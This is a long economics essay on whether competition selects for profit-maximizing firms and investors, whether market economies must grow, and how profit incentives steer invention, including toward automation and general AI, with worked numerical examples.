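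Penrose also thought that the analogy made the growth of firms seem inevitable. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to breeding a rose by sacrificing the buds around it, and called this the working out of "a law of nature and a law of God". But Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, also grew because it negotiated secret railway discounts of a kind that Congress later banned. Penrose's objection about inevitability is the more important one here, because it applies to anyone who treats the results of competition as fixed in advance.

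### Firms that follow routines

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and the economist Richard Nelson describe firms as collections of routines that they keep to as they grow, such as rules for setting prices, ordering stock and running machines. They drew on research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the 1950s and 1960s, which found that large companies mostly used standard operating procedures to decide on prices, inputs and output, without comparing all the alternatives each time. Winter cites a later experiment in which pairs of people practised a joint task. The results suggested that the pairs stored their routine in the kind of memory that holds skills like riding a bicycle, which helps explain why routines last.

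A typical model of this kind repeats four steps:

1. Each firm produces goods by its current routines, and the total output determines the price.
2. Firms that make a profit invest it and grow, while firms that make a loss shrink.
3. Firms that are dissatisfied with their profits search for better methods, by experimenting or by copying others, and adopt what they find if it looks like an improvement.
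4. The new mix of firms and methods determines the next period's output and price.

The firms in such a model seek profit but do not maximize it, yet Friedman's conclusion can still hold. Blume and Easley report that if prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, the firms that happen to act like maximizers grow fastest and eventually dominate the industry. But Nelson and Winter warn that when market conditions change, a different rule may become the most profitable. Winter adds that the methods available to a firm result from what firms have learned so far, so there is no permanent list from which to pick the best.

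### The arithmetic of selection

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation, which works equally well for firms. Let $s_i$ be the market share of firms of type $i$, and let $g_i$ be their growth factor, so that a firm with a factor of 1.05 grows by 5% a year. The next year's shares are

$$s_i'=s_i\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g},\qquad \bar g=\sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

where $\bar g$ is the average growth factor. Types that grow faster than average gain market share, and the others lose it.

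Suppose that three types of firm start with equal shares and have growth factors of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10:

| Growth factor | Share at the start | Share after 1 year | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 33.3% | 31.7% | 0.8% |
| 1.05 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| 1.10 | 33.3% | 34.9% | 90.4% |
| **Average factor** | **1.0500** | **1.0516** | **1.0948** |

No firm has improved, but the average has risen because the faster firms now make up more of the market. The size of the rise depends on how much the firms differ:

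$$\bar g'-\bar g=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\bar g}=\frac{0.00167}{1.05}\approx 0.0016$$

This is a simple version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection," which the British statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Some accelerationists, who believe that technological and capitalist development propels itself, appeal to this theorem, but it does not imply endless improvement, because selection uses up the variance it depends on. Once the fastest type has the whole market, the variance is zero and the average stays at 1.10 until someone introduces a better method.

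The theorem also covers only the direct effect of selection while conditions stay the same. Fisher expected the environment to keep getting worse, partly because rival organisms were improving too, and thought this would usually cancel most of the gain in fitness.

Fixing a market's total sales has a similar effect. Each type's actual growth factor becomes $g_i/\bar g$. In the first year the slowest firms shrink by 4.8%, the middle ones stay the same size and the fastest grow by 4.8%. Market shares change as before, but average growth is zero every year. In the second year the middle firms also begin to shrink, by about 0.15%, although they perform as well as before. The average of $g$ still rises, but it now measures how good firms are at taking customers from each other.

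Selection can even make the average worse if a firm's success depends on what its rivals do. Suppose that firms that do not advertise grow by 10% a year when nobody else advertises. A firm that advertises always grows 2 percentage points faster than one that doesn't, because it takes customers from others. But each extra advertiser adds to everyone's costs, because firms have to spend more on keeping their customers. If $q$ is the share of the market held by advertisers, the growth factors are

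$$g_{\text{no ads}}=1.10-0.08q,\qquad g_{\text{ads}}=1.12-0.08q$$

Firms that advertise grow faster at every value of $q$, so they take over the market. Once every firm advertises, they all grow by 4% a year, whereas they would all grow by 10% if none did. Each firm is then paying for advertising that no longer gives it an advantage, much as trees in a forest all grow tall without getting more light than their neighbors.

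### When growing firms change prices

One firm's success depends on other firms mainly because of prices. A growing firm sells more, which tends to lower the price of its product, and buys more, which tends to raise the price of its materials.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) studies an economy in which owners can invest only in their own firms and cannot borrow. It proves the first half of Friedman's claim under fairly mild conditions. If two owners are equally patient, and one maximizes profit while the other keeps earning a lower return, the second owner's share of the economy's capital shrinks toward zero. But the second half, that the economy then behaves like a textbook equilibrium, can fail even when every surviving firm maximizes profit.

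A simple case illustrates the problem. Chicken farmers spend £1 on each bird, raise it as cheaply as anyone can, and put all their revenue into next year's flock. Demand is so inflexible that doubling the number of chickens cuts the price to a quarter:

- This year the farmers have £2 million, so they raise 2 million chickens. The price is 50p, and they take in £1 million.
- Next year they can afford only 1 million chickens. The price rises to £2, and they take in £2 million.
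- The year after that they raise 2 million again.

The market has an equilibrium, with about 1.4 million chickens at £1 each, but the farmers never reach it. They alternate between too many chickens and too few. Blume and Easley give examples of such cycles, as well as chaotic paths that never repeat. The outcomes along these paths need not be Pareto efficient. In one example, the economy even produces less than it could with the same resources.

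Luck makes it harder still for selection to favour maximizers. Blume and Easley describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on whether the firms that survive are those that maximize the expected value of their dividends. Dutta and Radner found that such firms do not keep unlimited reserves, because beyond some point their owners are better off taking the money out. Suppose a firm never keeps more than £3 million and loses £1 million in a bad year. Three bad years in a row will eventually come and bankrupt it. A firm that kept everything it earned would have a better chance of lasting, but its owners would receive no dividends.

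A capital market would help with some of these problems, since the chicken farmers could borrow in lean years. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund badly run firms, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If their forecasts differ, a badly run firm can last as long as its backers have money, so we also need to know which investors keep their money.

### Which investors survive?

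In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler should bet to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. The rule is to divide the money among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

Suppose that 60% of summers are wet. Each year Dora and Ed put all their money into claims that pay out if the summer is wet or if it is dry. Dora follows Kelly's rule and splits her money 60:40. Ed is too sure of rain and splits his 90:10. They pay the same prices, so a wet summer cuts Dora's wealth relative to Ed's by a third, and a dry summer quadruples it. After a typical ten years, with six wet summers and four dry ones, Dora's relative wealth has grown by a factor of

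$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{6}\times 4^{4}\approx 22$$

If the two of them make up the whole market and start with equal wealth, a claim that pays £1 in a wet summer costs 75p at first, the average of their bets. As Dora's share of the wealth grows, the price moves towards 60p, which matches the true probability. Economists have used this mechanism to argue that selection makes asset prices accurate.

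But Kelly's rule does not maximize expected wealth. Suppose both kinds of claim cost 50p. An investor who cares only about average returns will put everything into wet summers, because the expected gain is 20% a year, compared with 4% for Dora's split. The first dry summer ruins that investor, who has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten years. Dora's wealth typically grows by 2% a year. Selection can therefore eliminate investors who are rational and correctly informed. Blume and Easley add that the surviving investors may follow rules that no rational person would choose.

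Saving matters as well as accuracy. Dora gains only about 0.5% a year on a less accurate investor who splits their money 65:35. But if that investor reinvests 96% of their wealth each year and Dora reinvests 95%, the difference in saving makes Dora lose about 1% a year relative to them, so the less accurate investor ends up with nearly everything.

The result is more favourable to rationality when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, and when all investors plan their saving and investments to suit themselves. If total resources are also bounded, each investor's survival depends on an index, which for a simple repeated gamble like the weather is

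$$\ln\beta_i-\sum_s \pi_s\ln\frac{\pi_s}{q_{is}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures investor $i$'s patience, $\pi_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$, and $q_{is}$ is the probability that investor $i$ assigns to it. The second term is a penalty for wrong beliefs and is zero when an investor's beliefs are correct. An investor whose index is lower than another's eventually loses all their wealth. If all investors are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive, whatever their attitude to risk.

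People sell what they expect never to need. Someone who is certain that 90% of summers are wet thinks it practically impossible that only 60% will be wet in the long run, so they will give up everything they would have consumed in that case for more in the cases they think likely. When only 60% of summers do turn out to be wet, they have nothing left to consume.

When markets are incomplete, this protection can fail. Suppose overconfident investors bid up share prices. Sensible investors see that shares are a poor buy and have nothing better to invest in, so they spend more and save less. This is the right choice for them, but it gradually leaves most of the wealth to the overconfident. Blume and Easley show that such investors can keep badly run firms going indefinitely by funding them. No real economy has markets for every possible event, so the favourable result is at best an approximation.

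The economist Thomas Norman notes a further assumption, that the true path of the economy does not depend on what investors believe. Weather fits this assumption, but a recession may not, because people who expect one may spend less and help to bring it on.

### Evidence from factories

Firms in the same industry differ a great deal in efficiency. The economist Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If selection were fast and strong, firms in the same industry would be about equally efficient.

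One explanation is that selection is slow and noisy. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models of competition in which weak strategies survive because they became established early. In another model, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, each firm's results depend on skill and luck. If luck tends to persist and is sometimes extreme, the very best results come mostly from luck, and selection can favour less skilled firms.

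Another explanation is that markets select for profitability, and only indirectly for efficiency. Most data on firms record revenue but not physical output, so a bakery that charges twice as much for the same loaf looks twice as productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated output from price by studying American factories that made nearly uniform products, such as ice, concrete and white bread, for which the census had recorded quantities. Efficient factories tended to charge less. Survival depended on profitability, which both efficiency and strong demand increased, but differences in demand mattered more. For example, an inefficient concrete plant with no competitor nearby may outlast a more efficient one in a crowded city.

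Later studies suggest that the strength of selection depends on policy and changes over time. Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2013) studied Colombian factories before and after the country cut its tariffs. Foreign competition made inefficient factories more likely to close, which raised average productivity. In the United States, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that the link between a business's productivity and its growth had weakened since the 1980s, though the most productive businesses still tended to expand. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) compared manufacturers in several rich countries and found that a firm's growth depended more on whether its own productivity had recently risen than on how it compared with its rivals. This finding is hard to reconcile with Friedman's picture, in which efficient firms steadily displace the rest.

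### A changing set of possibilities

As Buchanan and Vanberg argued, a market has no fixed maximum because people make creative choices. For the same reason, even strong selection among firms has no fixed endpoint. In the nineteenth century, American companies cut ice from frozen lakes and shipped it as far as India. Competition favoured firms with better saws and insulation. Then refrigeration became cheap, and firms lost the lake-ice business they had nearly perfected.

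*Economics for a creative world* argues that such changes are a normal result of economic activity. At any time, existing goods make some new ones possible, which the paper calls the "adjacent possible". Light petrol engines, for instance, had made powered flight possible by 1900. Each successful product then creates opportunities that its makers had not considered. The iPad, for example, led to a book-scanning business that Apple presumably had not planned for. Yusuke Ohki, who had 2,000 books in a small Tokyo flat, scanned them into an iPad and realized that other people would pay for the same service. His company, BookScan, soon had competitors.

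Even old goods gain new uses that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as using a screwdriver as a radio aerial. But the paper does suggest that one quantity tends to rise, the number of different things people trade. By one estimate, the Yanomami of the Amazon rainforest have about 300 kinds of goods, while shops in New York sell about 10 billion. New goods create uses for further goods, so the number can keep growing without anyone aiming to increase it. The paper adds that this is "not an iron law". Trade collapsed in ancient Rome after its institutions changed, and people eventually paid their taxes in kind. The number also depends on whether two sizes of the same screw count as one good or two.

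Selection among firms reliably increases the market share of practices that make firms grow faster than their current rivals under current conditions, provided that firms keep to those practices. Profit is usually the main source of that growth, though cheap loans, patient owners and subsidies can take its place. Selection is therefore directional, but the practices it favours change when prices, laws, tastes or rivals change.

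Governments can change what competition selects for, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators and foam. While CFCs were legal, competition favoured firms that made and used them cheaply. After countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out, competition favoured firms with good substitutes, and CFC production fell almost to zero and did not return to its old level. Around 2013, however, emissions of CFC-11 began to rise again. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers were using it illegally because it was cheaper than the alternatives. Emissions fell again after the authorities tightened enforcement.

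## Do market economies aim at growth?

Competition favours whatever makes a firm grow faster than its rivals, but firms can take customers from each other for years while total sales stay the same. Growth of the whole economy therefore needs a separate explanation. In one famous model, competition produces the fastest possible growth, but only under assumptions that real economies do not meet.

### An economy that grows as fast as it can

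The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, described an economy in which people make goods out of other goods. Farmers use ploughs to grow corn, for example, and smiths eat corn while they make ploughs. Each process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. The most important assumptions are these:

- Doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its outputs.
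- Labour and natural resources can expand without limit.
- All income beyond the necessities of life goes back into production.

Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. A worker's food counts as an input, like a horse's hay.

The simplest case has only one good. Suppose one sack of seed corn yields 1.5 sacks after the farm workers have eaten what they need. If farmers replant all of that, the harvest grows by 50% a year. The interest rate is also 50%, because a farmer who borrows one sack can repay 1.5, and farmers competing for seed will offer that much.

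With many goods and several ways to make each, prices determine which processes people use. In equilibrium, no process makes a profit after paying interest, nobody uses a process that makes a loss, and any good in surplus is free. Von Neumann proved that such an equilibrium exists and that the economy's growth factor $\alpha$ equals its interest factor $\beta$. In the corn economy, both are 1.5.

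He also proved that no feasible plan grows faster. Suppose that another plan would multiply the stock of every good by $\alpha'$ each year. It runs process $i$ at level $x_i$, and at level 1 that process uses $a_{ij}$ units of good $j$ and produces $b_{ij}$. At the equilibrium prices $p_j$,

$$\alpha'\sum_{i,j}x_i\,a_{ij}\,p_j\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}x_i\,b_{ij}\,p_j\;\le\;\beta\sum_{i,j}x_i\,a_{ij}\,p_j$$

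The middle term is the value of the plan's output. It is at least $\alpha'$ times the cost of the inputs, because the plan produces at least $\alpha'$ times as much of each good as it uses. It is at most $\beta$ times that cost, because no process makes a profit after interest. So $\alpha'$ cannot exceed $\beta$, the rate at which the economy is already growing.

This growth factor passes two tests that the weighted sums of utility could not pass together. Von Neumann specified it in advance, and it depends only on technology, so it would stay the same if every plough changed hands. But ownership makes no difference only because the third assumption forces all owners to behave alike. If they may eat some of the surplus corn, growth depends on how much they eat:

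| Share of the harvest eaten | Seed for next year, per sack sown | Growth | Share of the profit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 sacks | 50% | 100% |
| A fifth | 1.2 sacks | 20% | 40% |
| A third | 1 sack | None | None |

In each row, growth equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profit the owners save. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* derives the same relation for an economy with many goods. If a frugal farmer sold the fields to a duke who ate a third of every harvest, growth would fall from 50% to zero, and nothing in the corn market would raise it again.

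### The turnpike theorem

Fast growth can also be useful to someone who wants something other than growth. Suppose an estate uses corn and timber to produce more of both. From $a$ tonnes of corn and $b$ tonnes of timber, it can produce $3\sqrt{ab}$ tonnes the next year, in any mixture the manager chooses. It starts with 80 tonnes of corn and 20 of timber, and the manager wants as much as possible in ten years, in the same four-to-one mixture.

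If the manager keeps that mixture throughout, the total grows by 20% a year and reaches about 620 tonnes. But the estate grows fastest, by 50% a year, when it has equal amounts of corn and timber. If the manager switches to equal amounts at the first harvest and back to four-to-one at the last, the estate ends up with about 4,600 tonnes.

In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the path of fastest balanced growth to a turnpike, an American toll road worth a detour on a long journey. The turnpike theorem states that, under suitable conditions, the best plan over a long period stays close to this path most of the time, whatever stocks the planner has at the start or wants at the end.

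A manager who wanted only timber would run the estate exactly the same way until the last harvest. Rapid accumulation is therefore poor evidence of what people are accumulating for. A country that builds steelworks quickly may be preparing for a war or saving for its people's retirement.

### How much do people want to save?

The turnpike theorem applies to a planner who cares only about the final stock, but most people also want to consume along the way. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save if it cares about consumption at every date. In its modern form, the Ramsey rule is

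$$g=\frac{r-\rho}{\sigma}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, $r$ is the return on saving, $\rho$ is the rate at which savers discount later enjoyment (their impatience), and $\sigma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as they get richer.

Saving a pound means spending it later, when it will be worth less to the saver. Its value falls by $\rho$ a year because of the wait, and by about $\sigma g$ a year because the saver is getting richer. People save more until these two losses add up to the return $r$. This gives $r=\rho+\sigma g$, which can be rearranged into the rule.

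If the return is 5% and $\sigma$ is 1.5, savers with an impatience of 2% choose consumption growth of 2% a year. Savers with an impatience of 5% choose no growth, and those with an impatience of 8% run down their wealth. All three groups are optimizing with the same investments available. To grow as fast as von Neumann's economy, with $g$ equal to $r$, they would have to put off all enjoyment forever.

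This example holds the return fixed, but in a real economy the return tends to fall as people save more. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are not enough hands to use them. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

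In the standard model of an economy like this, long-run growth in income per person comes from technology that makes workers more productive. If that technology improves by 2% a year, consumption will eventually grow by 2% a year however patient people are. Patience affects the return on saving instead. With $\sigma$ at 1.5, the return settles at 5% if savers' impatience is 2%, and at 8% if their impatience is 5%. The more impatient society ends up with less capital and lower income, but the same growth rate.

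### Must a market economy grow?

Owners might also reinvest because they have no choice. Karl Marx argued that competition forces each capitalist to keep "extending his capital, in order to preserve it". If he is right, growth could be compulsory even if nobody wants it.

Richters and Siemoneit (2017) review arguments of this kind in *Fear of stagnation*. They define a growth imperative for a whole economy as a built-in mechanism that makes growth necessary for economic stability, whatever people want. For a single firm or person, it means outside conditions that force them to increase their economic efforts or face ruin.

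Joseph Schumpeter agreed with Marx that a capitalist economy cannot stand still, but thought that Marx had not shown why owners must accumulate. The ecological economist Philip Lawn doubts that they must. When the Marxian economist Richard Smith argued that firms must "grow or die", Lawn answered that the real rule is "profit or die". A bakery that makes £50,000 a year after replacing its worn-out ovens can pay all of it to its owner and stay the same size for decades. It can also earn more by baking better bread or cutting waste.

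Other writers look to banking for the source of the compulsion to grow. Binswanger (2009), in *Is there a growth imperative in capitalist economies*, argues that if growth falls below some positive rate, firms as a group make losses, and the economy spirals downwards as they close. Suppose firms owe banks £100 and pay £5 a year in interest. The banks spend £4 of this on wages and dividends, which comes back to firms as sales, and keep £1 as extra capital. Firms then take in £1 less than they pay out, unless somebody borrows more.

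The argument is weakest in assuming that the bank must keep the £1. Banks need capital as a cushion against bad loans, but Richters and Siemoneit object that a bank whose lending is not growing has no obvious need for a larger cushion each year, so it could pay out the £1 as well. Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating an economy in which all money is bank credit. Banks in the simulation had to hold safe assets worth 8% of their risky loans, yet the economy could stay the same size, and could move from growth to a stationary state without a crash.

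Binswanger (2015) replied that two other critics of the model, Zsolt Gilányi and Reeves Johnson, had also found a growth imperative. That agreement gives his conclusion some support, but it does not explain why banks would keep adding capital when their lending is flat.

Richters and Siemoneit think the strongest pressure comes from new technology. If one bakery buys an oven that halves its costs, a rival may have to buy one too or close. This pressure can force a firm to invest even if its owner would be happy with the old income. The economy does not necessarily grow as a result, because the bakeries may end up selling the same amount of bread with fewer bakers.

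Governments have a reason to want growth. If output per hour rises by 2% and total output stays the same, the economy needs about 2% fewer hours of work. Unless everyone works shorter hours, some people lose their jobs, and the government collects less tax and pays more in benefits. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that governments probably depend on full employment, and pursue growth because they see no other way to maintain full employment.

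### Economies that have stopped growing

Several market economies have gone a long time with little or no growth. Italy's income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Japan's total output, measured in yen at current prices, was lower in 2012 than in 1997. Businesses in both countries kept operating, and many made profits. This counts against the theory that an economy must either grow or collapse. Binswanger could answer, though, that the Japanese government borrowed heavily throughout, which may have replaced the missing private loans.

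Japan is also a good case for the obstacle test. Its central bank cut interest rates to zero and bought huge quantities of bonds, while the government built roads and bridges and cut taxes. When one policy failed, officials tried another, so they were clearly aiming at growth. But Japan did not return to the growth rates of the 1980s, and officials would hardly have needed so many policies if the economy tended to return to those rates by itself.

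Companies do not reinvest everything either. Between 2003 and 2012, large American companies in the S&P 500 spent about nine tenths of their profits on dividends and buying back their own shares. These payouts do not necessarily reduce total investment, because shareholders can put the money into new companies. But the decision then belongs to the shareholders, who may spend the money instead.

Population is another problem for von Neumann's model, which in effect treats families as a process that turns food into labour as fast as growth requires. Falling births in rich countries show that real families do not work like this. Japan's population has been falling since about 2010, which reduces total output even if output per person stays the same.

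Output per person in the richest economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and profit-seeking firms developed much of the technology behind that growth. Market economies therefore tend strongly to grow when there are profitable inventions to exploit and people willing to invest in them, but that tendency can weaken for decades.

### When machines make machines

Full automation would bring an economy much closer to von Neumann's model. At present, people have to build, run and repair machines, so a shortage of workers eventually makes extra machines less useful. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe what happens if machines can do all the work that people do. In the simplest case, output is

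$$Y=AK+BL$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of workers, and $A$ and $B$ are what each machine and each worker can produce in a year. Suppose that the economy can use its output either for consumption or to build more machines. Then $A$ is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

If each such machine can build 0.6 machines a year and a tenth of all machines wear out annually, an economy that uses all its machine-made output to build more machines grows by 50% a year. If it uses half, it grows by 20%, and if it uses a sixth, it only replaces what wears out. Machines need electricity and spare parts, but other machines can supply those, so growth no longer depends on a supply of workers or on paying them. In this example, wages stay the same while output grows, so their share of income shrinks towards zero.

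Automation would therefore make von Neumann's assumption about labour roughly true. His assumption about natural resources would still be false, because land is limited. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5%. If it stayed at 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, they calculate that long-run growth would be

$$g=\frac{1\%}{0.05}=20\%$$

With capital's present share of about a third, the same calculation gives 1.5%. In this version, technology sets the growth rate in the very long run, as it does in the standard model today. But until land becomes a serious constraint, growth depends heavily on how much people reinvest.

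Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for an economy with AGI, in which output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, even if the human population is shrinking. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows, without modeling anyone's decision to pay for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more computing, which improves AI further. The same loop can describe a single company that spends its revenue on chips.

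Someone still has to finance machines that can build more machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, argue that workers' savings may pay for some of the machines that replace them. Automation could therefore run short of funding if it cuts wages too soon. They call the point at which savings from the income of machines and their owners can fund further automation without workers' savings "automation breakaway".

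For example, suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year and needs £14 billion of investment to continue automating. Workers receive £60 billion and save 5% of it, or £3 billion. Owners receive £40 billion and save 30%, or £12 billion, so automation still depends on workers' savings. Now suppose a round of automation reduces output to £98 billion but raises the owners' income to £50 billion. Owners then save £15 billion, which is enough even if the investment needed has risen to £14.5 billion. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can become more self-sustaining in this way while making the economy less productive, which would not happen if the economy were maximizing output.

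How fast such an economy could grow depends mainly on how quickly machines can reproduce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the effective number of robots could double within months, even if their own earnings were the only source of finance. Partial automation would have much smaller effects. In the mildest of the three scenarios to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

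### Who would decide how much to reinvest?

Automation removes the need for workers, but it does not force anyone to reinvest. By the Ramsey rule, owners with an impatience of 5% would choose no growth when the return is 5%. If machines raised the return to 50% and $\sigma$ were still 1.5, the same owners would choose growth of 30% a year. They would consume two fifths of their profits and reinvest the rest because the reward for waiting had risen.

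If machines also keep getting better at building machines, the return keeps rising and eventually exceeds any fixed level of impatience. Trammell and Korinek show that saving then cannot fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth, unless people lose interest in extra consumption ever faster as they get richer. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), households also choose how much to save, and output still becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, but the result shows that very fast growth would not require people to value growth for its own sake, or capital to value it, as Land suggests capital does.

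The owners could still choose differently. An heir might spend a fortune on palaces, while a family trust might forbid its beneficiaries to touch the capital. American charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if they earned 50%. Trammell also considers an economy in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete to use it well. Voters or officials would then set the growth rate by deciding how much of the profit to hand out.

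With private ownership, the average saving rate would tend to rise because high savers would come to own most of the capital. Suppose machines return 50% a year, and half of them belong to people who consume all their profit and half to people who reinvest all of it. The economy grows by 25% in the first year. After ten years the reinvestors own about 98% of the machines and growth is about 49%, even though nobody's saving habits have changed. Market selection can therefore move an automated economy towards von Neumann's maximum, provided that the high savers' heirs keep saving and the law lets them.

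Trammell discusses several laws that would change this, including a progressive tax on capital and a rule that owners must spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. Owners would try to avoid these laws, some by describing investments as spending and others by moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money into the other. The lower-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one after eight or nine years at a return of 5%, but after only one year at 50%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that if one country allowed industry to grow as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

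A tax in one country might therefore do little to slow world growth, because each owner would gain by avoiding it. If every country enforced the tax, it would be much harder to avoid. Owners would then have less reason to save, growth would slow, and no one could restore the old growth rate just by moving a factory.

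## Do markets steer invention toward general intelligence?

Economists have long studied how profit affects what people try to invent. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when labour or a material becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The modern version of this idea is called directed technical change.

### Why invention follows money

*Distorted Innovation* (2023), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, models researchers as moving to whichever field pays them more. A field can pay well because its market is large or because something in it is scarce and therefore expensive.

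Acemoglu reviews historical examples of both forces. During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut Britain off from American cotton. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle, and inventors patented many new spinning machines. After the dust storms of the 1930s ruined farmland in the American Midwest, plant breeders worked hardest on the crops that had suffered most. Which force is stronger depends on how easily buyers can substitute one thing for another. Inventors followed the growing market for Indian cotton because mills could switch to it, but they followed the rising price of the damaged crops because those were harder to replace.

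The effects can be large. When the number of potential customers for a type of drug grows by 1%, companies introduce about 4% more new drugs of that type. Countries whose workforces are ageing faster file more patents for robots and other automation. When the United States stopped admitting about half a million Mexican farm workers under the Bracero programme, farmers bought machines, and farm wages hardly changed.

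But inventors follow money rather than need. Medical research responds to how much illness a disease causes in rich countries but not in poor ones. If poor patients became rich, research would shift toward their diseases, so its direction fails the stability test, as the duke's racehorses did.

The expensive input that AI could replace is labour. People around the world earn roughly $60 trillion a year from work, about half the value of everything the world produces. The world's crude oil, by comparison, costs less than $3 trillion a year. A company that could replace even a small part of that labour could become extremely rich.

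The wage bill gives inventors a strong incentive to automate work, but they can do it one job at a time. American software developers together earn more than $200 billion a year, about twice as much as lorry drivers, which helps to explain why AI companies put so much effort into programming. Programming is also easier to automate, because a computer can often check whether a program works, while a self-driving lorry's error may kill someone.

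### One general system or many narrow ones?

Profit can favour a general system because its developer pays for training once and can then sell it for thousands of uses. It can also favour narrow systems, which are often cheaper to run.

Suppose a general system costs $5 billion to train and 10 cents for each task it performs. A narrow system costs $20 million to train for a single job and 1 cent per task. Once the general system exists, the cheaper choice depends on how often people need the job done:

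| Tasks a year | Cost of a new narrow system | Cost of using the general system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $20.1 million | $1 million |
| 222 million | $22.2 million | $22.2 million |
| 1 billion | $30 million | $100 million |

The general system is cheaper for rare jobs, and the narrow one is cheaper for very common jobs. If every job were as rare as the one in the top row, the general system would recoup its training cost after about 260 jobs. If a few very common jobs made up most of the market, perhaps nobody would train it.

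General systems can also be better than specialized ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model with an emphasis on financial text, and researchers soon found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 did better on several financial tasks. Many jobs also need wide knowledge. A programmer, for example, has to understand a customer's complaint as well as the code. But AlphaFold, a narrow system, could predict the shapes of proteins, which no general chatbot of its time could do.

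An industry may also switch between the two. *Innovation and Competition on a Rugged Technological Landscape* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2023) models companies that can either go beyond the existing range of products or settle in a gap between two of them. Going further is riskier, because nobody knows how good the product is until it is on sale. The companies in the model alternate between the two strategies and often change direction. So even a strong profit motive need not produce steady progress towards more general systems.

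### Research in the wrong places

Markets may not steer invention in the direction that benefits people most. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. If AI did all the world's work for free, 2% of the value would still be over $1 trillion a year, so the incentive to build AGI would remain. But when innovators capture so little, small differences in how much they can capture have a big effect on what they choose to work on. For example, a company can make money more easily from a chatbot with a monthly fee than from a published idea that people can use without paying.

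Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) shows that researchers can choose the wrong problems even if they capture the full value of their inventions. Suppose two researchers can each work on one of two problems, worth £100 million and £60 million, and each has a 50% chance of solving whichever they choose. If both work on the more valuable problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so their work is worth £75 million on average. If they split up, it is worth £80 million. But each expects £37.5 million, half of the £75 million, from staying on the more valuable problem and only £30 million from switching, so both stay.

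The second researcher adds only £25 million to the value of the work and takes the other £12.5 million from the first. More generally, if $m$ researchers work on a problem worth $z$ and solve it with probability $P(m)$, each of them expects

$$\frac{P(m)\,z}{m}$$

while one more researcher adds only $P'(m)\,z$, which is smaller because extra researchers help less and less. In a standard model of patent races, this pulls too many people into "hot" fields. Researchers also hurry too much, because a valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year. Patents don't help, since they give people rights over solutions and not over open problems. In one rough calculation that ignores the hurry, the best allocation of researchers is worth up to 20% more than the market's.

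AI now attracts many companies, but crowding does not necessarily bring AGI closer. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds that companies race for easy inventions of little value, and also take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the proceeds. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) adds that the racing gets worse as a field becomes more lucrative. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value. Developing the vaccine first is worth 13 in total, and developing the treatment first is worth 11. A lone company that got both payoffs might well start with the vaccine. A company with fifty rivals is unlikely to get the second payoff, so it mostly wants to be first with something, and the treatment is quicker to develop.

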